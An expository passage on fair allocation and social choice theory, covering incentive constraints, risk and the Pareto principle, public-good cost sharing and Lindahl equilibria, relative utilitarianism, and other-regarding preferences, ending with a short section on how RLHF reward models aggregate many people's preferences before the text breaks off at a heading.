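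Suppose Vera and Walt each have €20,000 and the same illness. Vera would give up €8,000 to be cured and Walt would give up €2,000, whatever their incomes. The planner has €10,000 to spend on them. A treatment costs €3,000 per person and removes half the harm, so it is worth €4,000 to Vera and €1,000 to Walt. The planner knows that one of them minds the illness more, but not which one.

| Policy | Vera's equivalent income | Walt's equivalent income | Would both tell the truth? |
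|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment and €4,500 for Vera, €2,500 for Walt | €20,500 | €20,500 | No |
| €5,000 each | €17,000 | €23,000 | Yes |
| Treatment and €2,000 each | €18,000 | €21,000 | Yes |
| Free choice between treatment with €3,000 and no treatment with €4,000 | €19,000 | €22,000 | Yes |

A planner who knew Vera's and Walt's preferences would choose the first policy, which makes them equally well off at the highest possible level. But if she has to ask them, Walt will claim to mind the illness as much as Vera does. He would then get the treatment and €4,500, which would give him an equivalent income of €23,500 instead of €20,500.

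To get truthful answers, the planner must offer packages such that neither person prefers the one intended for the other. For people the planner cannot tell apart, this is the same as the no-envy test. The last three policies pass it. Under the last one, Vera takes the treatment and Walt, who is indifferent between the two, can take the cash.

With a complete ranking, the planner can still choose among these three. If she compares the lowest equivalent incomes, the free choice ranks first with €19,000. It is also the best policy of this kind under which people would report truthfully. If she added more than €3,000 to the treatment, less than €4,000 would remain for the person without it, so Walt would want the treatment too and the budget would not cover both.

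The fair income tax follows the same logic. Maniquet and Sprumont (2010), in *Sharing the cost of a public good*, take what they call an incentive-constrained axiomatic approach to a project that benefits everyone. In each case, fairness principles determine the ranking, and people's incentives limit the options the planner can apply it to.

In the example, the need for truthful answers leaves Vera €3,000 worse off than Walt. To reduce the gap, the planner would need evidence that does not depend on what the two tell her, such as choices they made before they knew about the scheme.

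## Ranking allocations whose results are uncertain

So far, the planner has known what each policy would give each person. When results are uncertain, she can judge policies ex ante, by people's prospects, meaning the chances each person faces beforehand. She can also judge them ex post, by the allocations that might result, weighted by how likely they are.

Suppose a planner assigns Sara and Tom each an index, equal to the fraction of a reference basket that they find as good as their own bundle. A safe policy gives both an index of 0.45. Under a risky policy, a coin flip decides who gets 1 and who gets 0.1. Both judge gambles by their average index, so the risky policy is worth 0.55 to each, and both prefer it. A planner who compares policies by each person's prospects also prefers it, however much priority she gives the worst-off, because it improves both prospects equally.

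But whichever way the coin lands, someone ends up at 0.1, so leximin ranks the result below one where each person gets 0.45. Finite priority can lead to the same judgement. For example, the square roots of 1 and 0.1 add up to 1.32, and those of 0.45 and 0.45 add up to 1.34.

The planner therefore cannot keep all of the following:

- The Pareto principle for prospects: if everyone prefers one policy's prospects, that policy ranks higher.
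- Enough priority for the worst-off to prefer 0.45 each to 1 and 0.1.
- Statewise dominance: if one policy has a better result than another in every possible state of the world, it ranks higher.

### Measuring preferences over gambles

Economists usually describe attitudes to risk with von Neumann–Morgenstern utility. If a person's preferences over gambles meet certain consistency conditions, an analyst can assign a number to each outcome so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher average number.

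For instance, the analyst can set Sara's utility at 0 for an index of 0.1 and at 1 for an index of 1. He then asks what chance of getting 1 instead of 0.1 would be as good to her as 0.45 for certain. She answers 39%, so her utility at 0.45 is 0.39. Zoe is more cautious and judges gambles by the average square root of the index. She would want a 52% chance, so her utility at 0.45 is 0.52. She would refuse the coin flip, which is worth only an index of 0.43 to her.

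These numbers contain more information than an ordinal ranking. Squaring Sara's utilities would change which gambles she appears to prefer, whereas multiplying them all by ten or adding five would not. The analyst can therefore compare the sizes of Sara's own gains, but he cannot conclude that Zoe is better off than Sara at 0.45, because he chose the zero and unit of each scale.

### Harsanyi's theorem

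In 1955, John Harsanyi assumed that each person maximises expected utility, that the planner maximises expected social welfare, and that she respects the Pareto principle for prospects. He proved that social welfare must then be a weighted sum of people's utilities,

W = α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₙuₙ

Two gambles show why. In the first, a coin toss gives one of two people a utility of 1 and the other 0. In the second, a coin toss gives both people 1 or both 0. Each person has the same chances in both gambles, so everyone is indifferent and the planner must be too. If she gives the outcome (0, 0) a value of zero, the value of (1, 1) must equal the value of (1, 0) plus the value of (0, 1), so she cannot add anything for equality. The same reasoning at other levels of utility leads to the weighted sum.

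Harsanyi's theorem does not determine the weights. Suppose one policy gives Sara and Tom utilities of 0.8 and 0.3, and another gives them 0.3 and 0.7. With equal weights, the first policy has the higher weighted sum, 1.1 against 1.0. If Tom's weight is twice Sara's, the second has the higher sum, 1.7 against 1.4. Both rankings satisfy all of Harsanyi's conditions, and people's preferences give no reason to choose between them. Doubling Tom's weight has the same effect as doubling all his utilities, and their scale is arbitrary. Some rules, such as the one proposed in *Fair Utilitarianism* (Fleurbaey and Zuber, 2021), fix the weights by normalising utilities.

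Fleurbaey and Zuber (2017) point out in *Fair management of social risk* that the sum can also conflict with equality of resources when there is no risk. Suppose Sara's utility is her index, Zoe's is the square root of hers, and the two have equal weights. If they start at 0.45 each, moving 0.1 from Zoe to Sara raises total utility from 1.12 to 1.14. The sum therefore favors taking goods from Zoe because she is averse to risk, even though the transfer involves none.

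Harsanyi took his theorem as an argument for utilitarianism. Amartya Sen and John Weymark replied that a sum of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities need not be a sum of well-being, because these utilities represent choices between gambles and may not measure how well people's lives go.

### When everyone shares the same luck

In *Assessing risky social situations*, Fleurbaey (2010) rejected the Pareto principle for prospects but kept it for risks that create no inequality. He assumed that the planner already has comparable figures for people's situations, and that the average of a person's figures correctly measures her prospects. For Sara and Tom, the index provides comparable figures, and the average of each person's figures correctly measures that person's prospects.

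Fleurbaey argues that Sara and Tom agree on the flip only because neither knows how the coin will land. If they knew, the loser would prefer the safe policy. The planner already knows everything that matters to her, since one person will have 1 and the other 0.1, and she is impartial about who gets which. He thinks she should give more weight to informed preferences than to preferences based on ignorance, and give priority to the informed preferences of the worse-off.

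This reasoning does not apply if both people win or lose together. The planner then knows no more than they do about the final distribution, and the risk cannot make one of them worse off than the other. Fleurbaey therefore requires her to respect their shared preference in such cases.

This requirement, statewise dominance and the Pareto principle for sure outcomes together determine the form of the ranking. In each state of the world, the planner finds the equal equivalent, the level that would be just as good as the actual distribution if everyone had it. She can replace each distribution with its equal equivalent because of statewise dominance. Everyone then faces the same risk, so she can rank policies by the average equal equivalent.

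| Policy | Heads (Sara, Tom) | Tails (Sara, Tom) | Average equal equivalent, using square roots | Average equal equivalent, using the lowest index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.45, 0.45 | 0.45, 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Opposite luck | 1, 0.1 | 0.1, 1 | 0.43 | 0.10 |
| Shared luck | 1, 1 | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Sara gambles alone | 1, 0.45 | 0.1, 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.28 |

Both rules rank shared luck above the safe policy and opposite luck below it. A planner who averaged the sum of square roots would also reject shared luck, which scores 1.32 against 1.34 for the safe policy, and so would overrule Sara and Tom on a risk that creates no inequality.

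Suppose two people each have a one-in-two chance of dying from a hazard. Fleurbaey finds that, under this approach, preventing the hazard is most urgent if it is certain that exactly one of them will die, less urgent if their risks are independent, and least urgent if they will either both die or both survive. This is surprising because many people would consider a disaster that kills everyone especially important to avoid. He suggests that they are worried about the future generations who would never be born, and replies that the population the planner considers should already include everyone affected.

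A planner can respect people's preferences over prospects in more cases than when they all share the same luck. Fleurbaey shows that the planner can follow unanimous preferences whenever each policy keeps people in the same order in every state, and still give the worst-off as much priority as she likes. One such rule takes the lowest figure in each state and averages these across states, does the same for the second lowest and so on, and then applies leximin to the averages.

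### People who take no risk

The last row of the table is harder to defend. Sara wants to gamble, but a planner who uses the lowest index refuses because she might fall below Tom. If Tom had 0.05 for certain, leximin applied to the averages would let her gamble. So whether she may gamble depends on how well off Tom is, even though the gamble doesn't affect him. A planner who uses square roots allows this gamble but refuses some others that Sara would like.

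Fleurbaey proves that this problem is unavoidable. If the planner accepts statewise dominance and respects the wishes of every group that wants to take a shared risk affecting nobody else, she must rank prospects by a weighted sum of utilities, with no aversion to inequality. His earlier argument is much less convincing here, because the planner does not know whether Sara will win or lose.

The dead are the people who most clearly face no risk. A planner who counts everyone who has ever lived may have to find out how well off past generations were before she can judge a risk to future ones. If she leaves out the dead, her ranking may change as people die. Fleurbaey replies that it makes sense to worry that later generations may be worse off than their ancestors, as advocates of sustainability do. This seems reasonable for climate policy, but it only weakly supports stopping Sara from taking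 a risk because Tom is doing well. *Inequality aversion and separability in social risk evaluation* (Fleurbaey and Zuber 2012) showed that a planner who uses equal equivalents and wants to ignore the dead must use either the utilitarian sum or a special multiplicative formula.

### Fair rankings when some people are more cautious

In the fairness approach, the index measures resources and need not reflect attitudes to risk, so Sara and Zoe can have the same index and still disagree about gambles. *Fair management of social risk* covers such cases for rankings based on the endowment-equivalent or Walrasian index.

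The planner again replaces each possible allocation with its equal equivalent. She then finds the certain level that each person considers as good as the resulting gamble. Shared luck is worth 0.55 to Sara and 0.43 to Zoe, compared with 0.45 under the safe policy. Sara would therefore take the risk and Zoe would not, so the planner must decide whose attitude to risk counts.

If the planner maximises expected social welfare and respects unanimous preferences about shared risks, she must use a weighted sum of people's expected utilities from the equal equivalents. As in Harsanyi's theorem, these conditions do not determine the weights. She accepts shared luck for Sara and Zoe if their weights are equal, but refuses it if Zoe's weight is at least eight times Sara's. Here, though, the weights determine only how much each person's caution counts, while the priority given to the worst-off depends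 on the ranking the planner uses when there is no risk.

To narrow the choice, Fleurbaey and Zuber extend the Pareto principle to comparisons between a shared risk and a riskless, possibly unequal allocation. They also require that attitudes to risk not affect the ranking of riskless allocations, and that balanced transfers of the index to worse-off people never count as harmful. If one person is at least as cautious as everyone else about every gamble, the only remaining rule is to compare riskless allocations by the lowest index and judge risks by the attitude of the most cautious person. Under this rule, the planner would refuse shared luck for Sara and Zoe.

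A planner who finds absolute priority too extreme must either return to the weaker Pareto principle and choose the weights herself, or accept a less consistent ranking. In an example of the second option, three states are equally likely, and Yusuf and Sara receive equal amounts in each. Yusuf judges gambles only by their worst result, while Sara judges them by their average. For each policy, the planner takes the square root of its value to each person and adds the two.

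| Policy | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Worth to Yusuf | Worth to Sara | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 1 | 3 | 8 | 1 | 4 | 3.00 |
| G | 0 | 12 | 9 | 0 | 7 | 2.65 |

The planner prefers F now, but suppose she will soon learn whether state 3 has occurred. If it has, she will prefer G, because G will be worth 9 and F 8. If it has not, F will be worth 1 to Yusuf and 2 to Sara, while G will be worth 0 and 6, and she will prefer G by 2.45 to 2.41. She therefore already knows that she will prefer G whatever she learns. Yet she would accept a slightly worse version of F today to avoid choosing later, when F itself would still be available. This does not happen if she gives absolute priority to the worst-off.

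All these rules also leave out how fairly a policy distributes chances. Suppose one of two people will get a prize and the other nothing. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that Harsanyi's planner is indifferent between simply giving the prize to one of them and tossing a coin for it, although the toss gives both a chance. John Broome added that it would be better still if the toss determined whether both or neither got a prize, since the result would then be equal as well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it seems quite hard to construct a criterion that fits both judgements. One response is to count having had a fair chance as part of a person's final situation. Fleurbaey and Zuber do not build this into their rules, and they regard combining rationality with fair chances as largely an open question.

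### Keeping the Pareto principle for prospects

A planner who imposes the safe policy on Sara and Tom overrules both of them. According to Fleurbaey, Gajdos and Zuber (2014), anyone more egalitarian than Harsanyi's theorem allows must choose between irrationality and paternalism. The charge of paternalism is especially a problem for the fairness approach, because that approach lets people judge for themselves what their goods are worth, and their willingness to take risks with those goods seems to deserve similar respect.

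Defenders of the principle can also question the appeal to informed preferences. Nobody has that information when the planner must decide, and protecting the eventual loser means denying both people a prospect they prefer. Peter Hammond and Serge-Christophe Kolm have suggested that people may have a right to take risks and should then bear the consequences. Fleurbaey replies that people can be responsible for choosing a gamble but not for their luck in it. That is true, but Tom accepted the risk of bad luck in exchange for an equal chance of good luck, so he has a weaker complaint than someone who never had that chance.

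The planner can keep the principle in full by finding the certain level that each person considers as good as their own prospect and applying leximin to these levels. The flip then counts as 0.55 for both Sara and Tom and ranks above the safe policy. If everyone prefers their prospect under one policy, every level is higher under that policy, so leximin always ranks it higher too.

This method violates statewise dominance, even when the planner only compares two individuals. Suppose one coin toss decides whether Zoe gets 1 and Sara 0.95, or Zoe gets 0.1 and Sara 0.05. Zoe will have more than Sara however the coin lands, but the method counts her as worse off because her prospect is worth 0.43 to her, while Sara's is worth 0.50 to Sara.

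Fleurbaey and Zuber (2020) prove in *A new puzzle in the social evaluation of risk* that some sacrifice of this kind is unavoidable. If attitudes to risk do not matter when outcomes are certain, Sara and Zoe are equally well off whenever both have 1, and whenever both have 0.1. By dominance, they must also be equally well off when both face a coin flip between these levels. But they are equally well off with a certain 0.45 too, and the flip is better than that for Sara and worse for Zoe, so Sara must be better off than Zoe when both face the flip. The planner must therefore give up dominance, stop respecting each person's own attitude to risk, or let these attitudes affect her comparisons even when there is no risk. *Universal social welfare orderings and risk*, also by Fleurbaey and Zuber, extends the problem to policies that affect who will exist and what they will prefer.

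Fleurbaey illustrates the danger of giving up dominance with a case in which climate change will either help cold regions and harm hot ones or do the reverse, and both results are much worse overall than no change. If everyone's chances balance out, a planner who looks only at prospects will consider the change harmless, even though she knows she will later regard it as a disaster. She may also want to repeat a coin toss after seeing the result, since tossing again would restore equal prospects. Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal answer that she can take past chances into account and let the first toss stand.

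The two approaches disagree less when people face many independent risks. Suppose Sara and Tom face the original flip 100 times, and what matters is each person's average index over all the flips. There is a 98% chance that both averages will be above 0.45, and the lower one will typically be about 0.51. A planner who cares only about the worse-off person's final result should then accept the series, although she would refuse a single flip that determined the final results.

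## Ranking outcomes that everyone shares

A town can give Ann more apples than Bob, but they both use the same public park. Laws and most policies are also shared. Since everyone gets the same thing, nobody can envy anyone else's share, and the planner has nothing to transfer. People may still disagree strongly about which park or law to have, so a planner who wants equality of resources has to equalise something else.

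She could find the amount of the shared good that each person, if they got it for free, would consider as good as their actual situation, and compare people by that amount. She could also give everyone an equal budget to spend on public decisions, or put people's utilities on a common scale so that everyone's preferences have equal weight.

### Comparing people by a free park

Maya and Otto are the only users of a planned park and will share its cost. In thousands of euros, a park of x hectares is worth 12√x to Maya, who values each additional hectare less than the last, and 6x to Otto. Each hectare costs 8. The total gain is largest with 9 hectares, which are worth 36 to Maya and 54 to Otto and cost 72, leaving a gain of 18 to divide.

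| Way of sharing the cost | Maya pays | Otto pays | As good to Maya as a free park of | As good to Otto as a free park of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 36 | 36 | 0 hectares | 3 hectares |
| Each pays what the last hectare is worth to them, for every hectare | 18 | 54 | 2¼ hectares | 0 hectares |
| Egalitarian-equivalent | 24 | 48 | 1 hectare | 1 hectare |

The last row uses the method from Moulin's *Egalitarian-Equivalent Cost Sharing of a Public Good* (1987), which finds the largest park such that the planner can make everyone as well off as if they had that park for free. One free hectare is worth 12 to Maya and 6 to Otto, and together these use up the whole gain of 18. The method resembles Pazner and Schmeidler's, with a free park in place of the common bundle.

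Moulin showed that the result is in the core, meaning that no group could do better by building its own park with its own money. If Maya built one alone, she would gain at most 4.5, compared with 12 here. Equal shares fail this test because they leave her with no gain. Moulin also proved that his method is the only efficient one that never makes anyone worse off when building becomes cheaper and never leaves anyone worse off than they would be on their own.

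Maniquet and Sprumont (2004) extended the idea to a complete ranking in *Fair Production and Allocation of an Excludable Nonrival Good*. Their main condition, Free Lunch Aversion, applies when two people consume the same amount of the shared good, but one pays and the other receives money. Reducing the monetary gap between them is then an improvement.

The condition can still be applied under equal shares, even though Maya and Otto both pay 36. Maya's situation is as good to her as having one hectare and paying 12, and Otto's is as good to him as having one hectare and receiving 12. By Pareto indifference, the planner can judge these situations instead. In them, Otto receives money while Maya pays for the same size of park, so the condition favours moving money from him to her. If he gives her 12, each has one hectare for free, which is exactly as good to them as Moulin's division.

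The condition is restricted to payments of opposite signs because it could otherwise favor either person. If the planner described the same two situations with 16 hectares, Maya would pay 48 and Otto 78, and reducing that gap would help Otto instead. Payments have opposite signs only for parks between the two people's free-park figures. For those parks, the person with the lower figure always pays, so the condition can favor only that person. *Fair Production and Allocation of an Excludable Nonrival Good* combines this condition with two more standard conditions to derive a form of egalitarianism that measures each person's welfare by her free-park figure.

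Free Lunch Aversion has no effect if the town cannot pay people to use the park. For this case, *Sharing the cost of a public good without subsidies* derives the ranking by the lowest free-park figure from a weaker version of the condition and a continuity requirement. In *Welfare Egalitarianism in Non-Rival Environments*, Maniquet and Sprumont also derive a kind of welfare egalitarianism, but from a different principle, that the planner should reduce any welfare level above a legitimate upper bound.

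The method works well when the shared good comes in amounts and everyone likes more of it. Someone who does not care about parks pays nothing and gains nothing, which seems fair. But if the town is choosing between a park and a library, the planner again needs a reference mix of the two, which raises the same difficulties as choosing a reference basket. The method also works less well for a law that either permits or bans something, because such a law has no amount.

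### Equal budgets for public decisions

In 1970 the economist Duncan Foley defined an equilibrium for public goods and named it after Erik Lindahl, who had proposed related ideas about personalised taxes in 1919. In a Lindahl equilibrium, everyone buys the same bundle but faces different prices, unlike in Dworkin's auction, where people buy different bundles at the same prices.

Suppose Uma, Viktor and Wanda have €120,000 of public money to spend on a park, a playground and a library. Each controls €40,000. Uma and Viktor have the same preferences.

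| Project | Value of each euro to Uma and to Viktor | Value of each euro to Wanda | Price for Uma and for Viktor | Price for Wanda | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park | 1 | 0 | €0.50 | €0 | €20,000 |
| Playground | 0.6 | 0.6 | €0.30 | €0.40 | €100,000 |
| Library | 0 | 1 | €0 | €0.67 | €0 |

Each person's price for a project is the amount she contributes to every euro spent on it. Cookson, Ebadian and colleagues list the conditions for an equilibrium in *Proportional Fairness for Harmful Decisions*. Everyone can afford the chosen spending plan, and nobody could buy a plan she likes better with the same budget at her own prices. People's prices add up to one euro for each project that receives money, and to at most one euro for every other project. In the example, Uma gets two units of value per euro of her budget from either the park or the playground, so she has no reason to shift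 money between them. Wanda gets one and a half units per euro from either the playground or the library.

With linear utilities like these, the equilibrium is also the plan that maximises the product of people's utilities, known as the Nash product. Under this plan, Uma and Viktor each have a utility of 80,000 and Wanda has 60,000. Spending the whole budget on the park would give a higher sum of utilities but leave Wanda with nothing. If someone multiplied Wanda's numbers by ten, spending everything on the library would maximise the sum instead, but the same plan as before would maximise the product. The planner can therefore use the product without knowing whose preferences are stronger.

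Cookson and colleagues give a third description of the same plan, which is that no alternative would produce a positive average percentage change in people's utilities. Spending everything on the park, for example, would raise Uma's and Viktor's utilities by 50% each and reduce Wanda's by 100%, for an average change of zero.

Equal budgets protect minorities. *The Core of the Participatory Budgeting Problem* (2016) applied the equilibrium to cities that let residents vote on part of the public budget, because Foley had shown that it lies in the core, which here means that no group could use its share of the budget to get something all its members prefer. For example, Wanda could get 40 by spending her share on the library, which is less than 60. According to *Funding Public Projects* (2020), if some percentage of people value only certain projects, the Nash product gives those projects at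 least that percentage of the budget.

Uma and Viktor could each get 80 by spending their joint share on the park, the same as they get now. The whole gain from cooperating therefore goes to Wanda, just as the whole gain from specialising went to Ann in the fruit example. The cases are similar because, as Cookson and colleagues show, dividing private goods is a special case of choosing a shared outcome. Each option is a complete division, and the Lindahl equilibrium becomes the equal-budget auction. If Ann gets two points per apple and one per orange, and Bob gets one point per fruit, the product of their points is 28 × 14 = 392 under the auction and 24 × 16 = 384 under the egalitarian-equivalent division.

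### Where equal budgets and the Nash product diverge

The equilibrium depends only on what people would buy, so ordinal preferences over spending plans are enough to define it. The Nash product also needs a zero point for each person's utility. If Wanda already had a source of enjoyment worth 60 and the planner added that to her utility, spending everything on the park would give a higher product than the equilibrium plan, even though nobody's preferences over the plans had changed.

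A similar problem arises when projects can absorb only a limited amount of money. Kroer and Peters (2025) point out in *Computing Lindahl Equilibrium for Public Goods with and without Funding Caps* that the Nash product then loses its fairness properties, while the Lindahl equilibrium keeps them. For example, suppose Uma and Wanda share €100,000. Wanda gets ten units of value per euro from a nature trail that can use only €10,000, and one per euro from the library. Uma values only the park, which gives her one unit per euro. The Nash product is highest when the trail gets €10,000 and the park gets €90,000, because Wanda already has a high utility from the trail. But with her own €50,000, Wanda could fund the trail and give €40,000 to the library. From the standpoint of equal resources, she should not get a smaller share because she likes something cheap.

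Until recently, nobody knew an efficient way to compute the equilibrium with such caps. Kroer and Peters found one, which also works on large real datasets from participatory budgeting.

Many public decisions, such as where to put a landfill or a power plant, distribute burdens. Equal budgets are much less helpful for these decisions because a group can spend its share of a budget without harming anyone else, but any landfill site it chose would affect people outside the group. It is therefore unclear what the core should require. Cookson and colleagues found that Lindahl equilibria for shared burdens can be notably unfair outside some special cases. They propose a rule that converts burdens into goods and recovers one of their two versions of the core, but it does less well in those special cases.

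Some collective choices, such as which law to pass, can't be made by dividing a budget among the options. *Lindahl Equilibrium as a Collective Choice Rule* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2020) extends equal budgets to these choices by associating an economy of public goods with every collective choice problem. The resulting set of outcomes includes the one that maximises the Nash product. In Cookson and colleagues' model, people buy chances of each option, and the result is a lottery. If two people want opposite laws and neither benefits from the other's, the solution is a coin toss.

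This makes the Nash product awkward for ranking the laws themselves. Either law leaves one person with a utility of zero, so both have a product of zero, while the coin toss has ½ × ½ = ¼. A planner who maximised expected social welfare could not prefer the toss to both laws, though someone who shares Diamond's view of fair chances may welcome that preference. But in a large population, almost every law leaves somebody with her worst outcome, so the product ranks almost all laws equally.

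### Giving everyone the same scale

A planner who wants to rank outcomes by a weighted sum of utilities still has to choose the weights, which Harsanyi's theorem leaves open. Relative utilitarianism gives each person's best option a utility of 1 and her worst a utility of 0, places the others in between according to her choices between gambles, and adds up everyone's utilities. Raising a person's chance of getting her best option instead of her worst by one percentage point therefore counts equally for everyone.

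Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, showed that weakened versions of Arrow's axioms lead only to this rule. The main change is to independence, which no longer requires the social ranking to ignore changes in the intensity of people's preferences. To measure intensity, the planner has to look at options besides the two she is ranking, much as she looks at other bundles in the fairness approach.

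The main difficulty is that the scale depends on which options the planner includes. For example, Rosa and Samir have to choose between A and B, and later someone suggests D.

| Option | Rosa's utility | Samir's utility | Rescaled sum without D | Rescaled sum with D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| B | 0 | 6 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 |
| D | −10 | 0 | | 0 + 0 = 0 |

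A and B tie without D, but B wins by 1.5 to 1 when D is added. Rosa likes D less than both other options, and Samir likes it no more than A and less than B. But D doubles the distance between Rosa's best and worst options, so her preference for A over B takes up half of her scale. Anyone who controls the list of options could therefore help Samir by adding D. As *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) notes, Arrow pointed out in 1951 that rescaling is sensitive to options like D.

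Defenders reply that the planner should fix the set of options in advance. Dhillon and Mertens assume a set that includes, besides the options under discussion, each person's best and worst alternatives in a "universal" set. D would then either be in the set from the start or lie within everyone's existing range, so suggesting it would change nothing.

Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, show what we give up by accepting this reply. They separate two demands in Arrow's framework. The first is that preferences about options outside the current menu must not affect the ranking, and the second is that removing options from the menu must not change how the rest compare. No rule can meet both demands if the ranking must also obey the axioms of expected utility, respect the Pareto principle and treat people alike. A planner who relaxes the demand about removing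 options must rescale utilities over the current menu, and one who relaxes the demand about outside preferences must rescale them over all possible options.

In both cases, the relaxed condition still prevents options that are comparable to the others from affecting the ranking. An option is comparable to the others if each person is indifferent between it and some gamble over them. If D were worth 5 to Rosa instead of −10, it would be comparable to A and B, and the tie would remain.

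Peitler and Schlag use an example from David Pearce to show why outside options can matter. Four children would each have 1,001 toys under one policy and 1,000 under another. A fifth child would die under the first policy and live under the second. If the planner rescales over only these two policies, each child's better outcome scores 1 and the worse one 0, so the first policy wins by four to one. With two options and no indifference, this version of the rule is a majority vote. If the planner also includes possible policies under which each of the other children would die, an extra toy is only a tiny part of anyone's scale. The second policy then scores almost 5 and the first scores 4.

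Fixing the set prevents manipulation from one decision to the next, but the planner still has to justify the set. Suppose the distance between the best and worst possible options is 100 for Rosa and 20 for Samir. The difference between A and B is then 0.1 of her scale and 0.3 of his, so B wins. If the distances were 40 and 30, A would win by 0.25 to 0.2. Rosa's weight in a decision about a park may therefore depend on how much she fears an unrelated disaster. Deciding which goods belong to the endowment raised a similar difficulty, but there the claim to equal shares was a reason to use the endowment's proportions. It is harder to see why everyone's best and worst imaginable outcomes should be equally far apart.

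### Other scales and bargaining

*Quantifying Inefficiency* describes a measure that rescales utilities over efficient options only. This removes D, but an efficient option can cause the same problem. Suppose option E is worth −10 to Rosa and 7 to Samir. It is efficient because Samir likes it best. Adding it to A and B makes B win by about 1.36 to 1.

Another method divides each person's utilities by their standard deviation across the options, so that everyone's utilities are equally spread out. With this method too, adding D turns the tie into a win for B. The standard deviation depends on every option, so even listing B twice can change people's weights, which cannot happen if the weights depend only on each person's best and worst options.

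Bargaining theory measures gains from a status quo. Nash's solution maximises the product of people's gains, while Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky's solution gives everyone the same fraction of the largest gain they could have. If Rosa and Samir both get zero in the status quo, both solutions are a coin toss between A and B, and adding D makes no difference.

But if D is the status quo, Rosa already gains 10 from B, and both solutions are worse for her. Nash's selects B for certain, and Kalai and Smorodinsky's gives A only a one-in-three chance. Measuring gains from the status quo may predict well how people bargain, since someone with a lot to lose from a breakdown is in a weak position. But it is a poor way to give people equal claims, since Rosa gets less only because she started worse off. It would also reward Samir for threatening to bring about D.

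### People who care about what others receive

Many people care about more than their own bundles. Suppose Greta and Ivo each have 10 units of income, and a reform would give Greta 11 and Ivo 12. Greta opposes the reform because she would resent having less than Ivo.

Decerf and Van der Linden (2016), in *Fair social orderings with other-regarding preferences*, study whether the planner must take such feelings into account. They assume that people never resent each other so much that everyone would welcome the destruction of goods, so some way of sharing out extra goods would please everyone. They distinguish between counting people's concerns about others in efficiency principles, so that a change everyone prefers is an improvement whatever the reasons, and counting them in equality principles, so that they affect who is worse off.

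If equality means equality of resources and only the efficiency principles count these concerns, the planner can use a leximin ordering that ignores them. She can then compare Greta's 11 with Greta's earlier 10 and approve the reform. She may still be able to do this if the equality principles also count the concerns, as long as she still cares about equality of resources. If she moves away from that aim, she must use information about what people want for others.

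Rafael Treibich's 2015 working paper *Welfare egalitarianism with other-regarding preferences* is part of the literature on equalizing welfare among such people. A planner with this aim could find, for each person, the income that would be as good to that person as the actual situation if both people received it. Suppose Greta values her situation at her own income minus two units for every unit by which Ivo's income exceeds hers. The reform is then only as good to her as 9 units each, so a planner who gives priority to the worst-off would reject it, even though it would raise both incomes.

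This seems a strong reason to leave out envy, at least for someone who thinks people have equal claims to resources, because Greta has no claim to Ivo having less. Philosophers call removing objectionable preferences "laundering". Public opinion does not settle the matter. In a 1999 questionnaire study by Erik Schokkaert, about 60% of respondents thought it fair to give more to only one person even if inequality rose, but in a 2001 study by James Konow, up to 80% thought unequal increases were unfair. Neither study told respondents whether the people concerned minded what others received.

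When everyone shares the outcome, the planner cannot look only at each person's own bundle. Suppose a town considers banning Ivo's music. On a scale from 0 to 1, the ban would give 0.4 to each of three people who disapprove of the music but never hear it, and Ivo would lose a full unit. Relative utilitarianism favours the ban because the total gain of 1.2 exceeds Ivo's loss of 1. Equal weights limit meddling, since the more of her scale someone uses for Ivo's life, the less remains for her own, but a large group can still outweigh him. To protect Ivo, the planner has to separate people's interests in their own lives from their opinions about his, and may not be able to do so using votes or survey answers.

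Some concern for others should count in the social ranking. *Fair Social Ordering, Egalitarianism, and Animal Welfare* studies people who have a private good and also care about the welfare of other species, which is a public good. People may value that welfare differently. For example, Ingrid might give up €8,000 for a wildlife reserve, while Rolf would give up nothing. The paper shows that the planner cannot be egalitarian among people and also always respect their unanimous preferences.

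| Step | Reserve | Ingrid's money | Rolf's money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | No | €10,000 | €5,000 |
| Ingrid gives Rolf €1,000 | No | €9,000 | €6,000 |
| Ingrid pays €8,000 for a reserve | Yes | €1,000 | €6,000 |
| Rolf gives Ingrid €1,000 | Yes | €2,000 | €5,000 |
| Ingrid gets her €8,000 back and the reserve closes | No | €10,000 | €5,000 |

Both gifts reduce inequality of money, and both people are indifferent to the other two changes. The planner would therefore have to judge the last row better than the first, although they are identical.

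One solution in the paper is to respect unanimous preferences only when this does not reduce the welfare of other species, which rules out closing the reserve. The remaining steps give a lot of power to whoever cares most about animals. If Rolf gives Ingrid €2,500 in the fourth row instead of €1,000, each has €3,500, and the planner must prefer this to the starting point. Rolf has lost €1,500 because of a reserve he does not care about.

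## What AI systems trained on many people's feedback already assume

A chatbot's behaviour is largely a shared outcome too, because a company usually trains one model for many users who want different things. In the standard method for shaping this behaviour, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers ask people which answers they prefer and combine their choices into a single ranking, so the method already contains a social choice rule.

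### From many choices to one score

The process starts with a language model that can already write usable answers. The developer shows people two answers to the same prompt and asks which they prefer. She then trains a reward model, a program that gives every answer a score r. In the Bradley–Terry formula, which most reward models use, the chance that someone prefers answer x to answer y depends only on the difference between the two scores:

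P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(x) − r(y))))

If x and the other answer have equal scores, the chance that a person prefers x is 50%. It rises to 73% if x leads by 1 and to 88% if x leads by 2. The developer looks for the scores that make people's actual choices most likely. She then trains the language model to write high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

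The formula describes one person whose choices are somewhat erratic. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, point out that fitting it to many people's choices produces the preferences of a "mythical" user. If 70 out of 100 people choose x, x leads by 0.85, the same lead as if one person chose x 70 times out of 100. The lead is the same whether the other 30 people mind a little or a great deal. The method treats disagreement between people as hesitation within one person. It also gives every choice the same weight, whoever makes it, which already assumes something about how people's preferences compare.

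### The majority's favourite can lose

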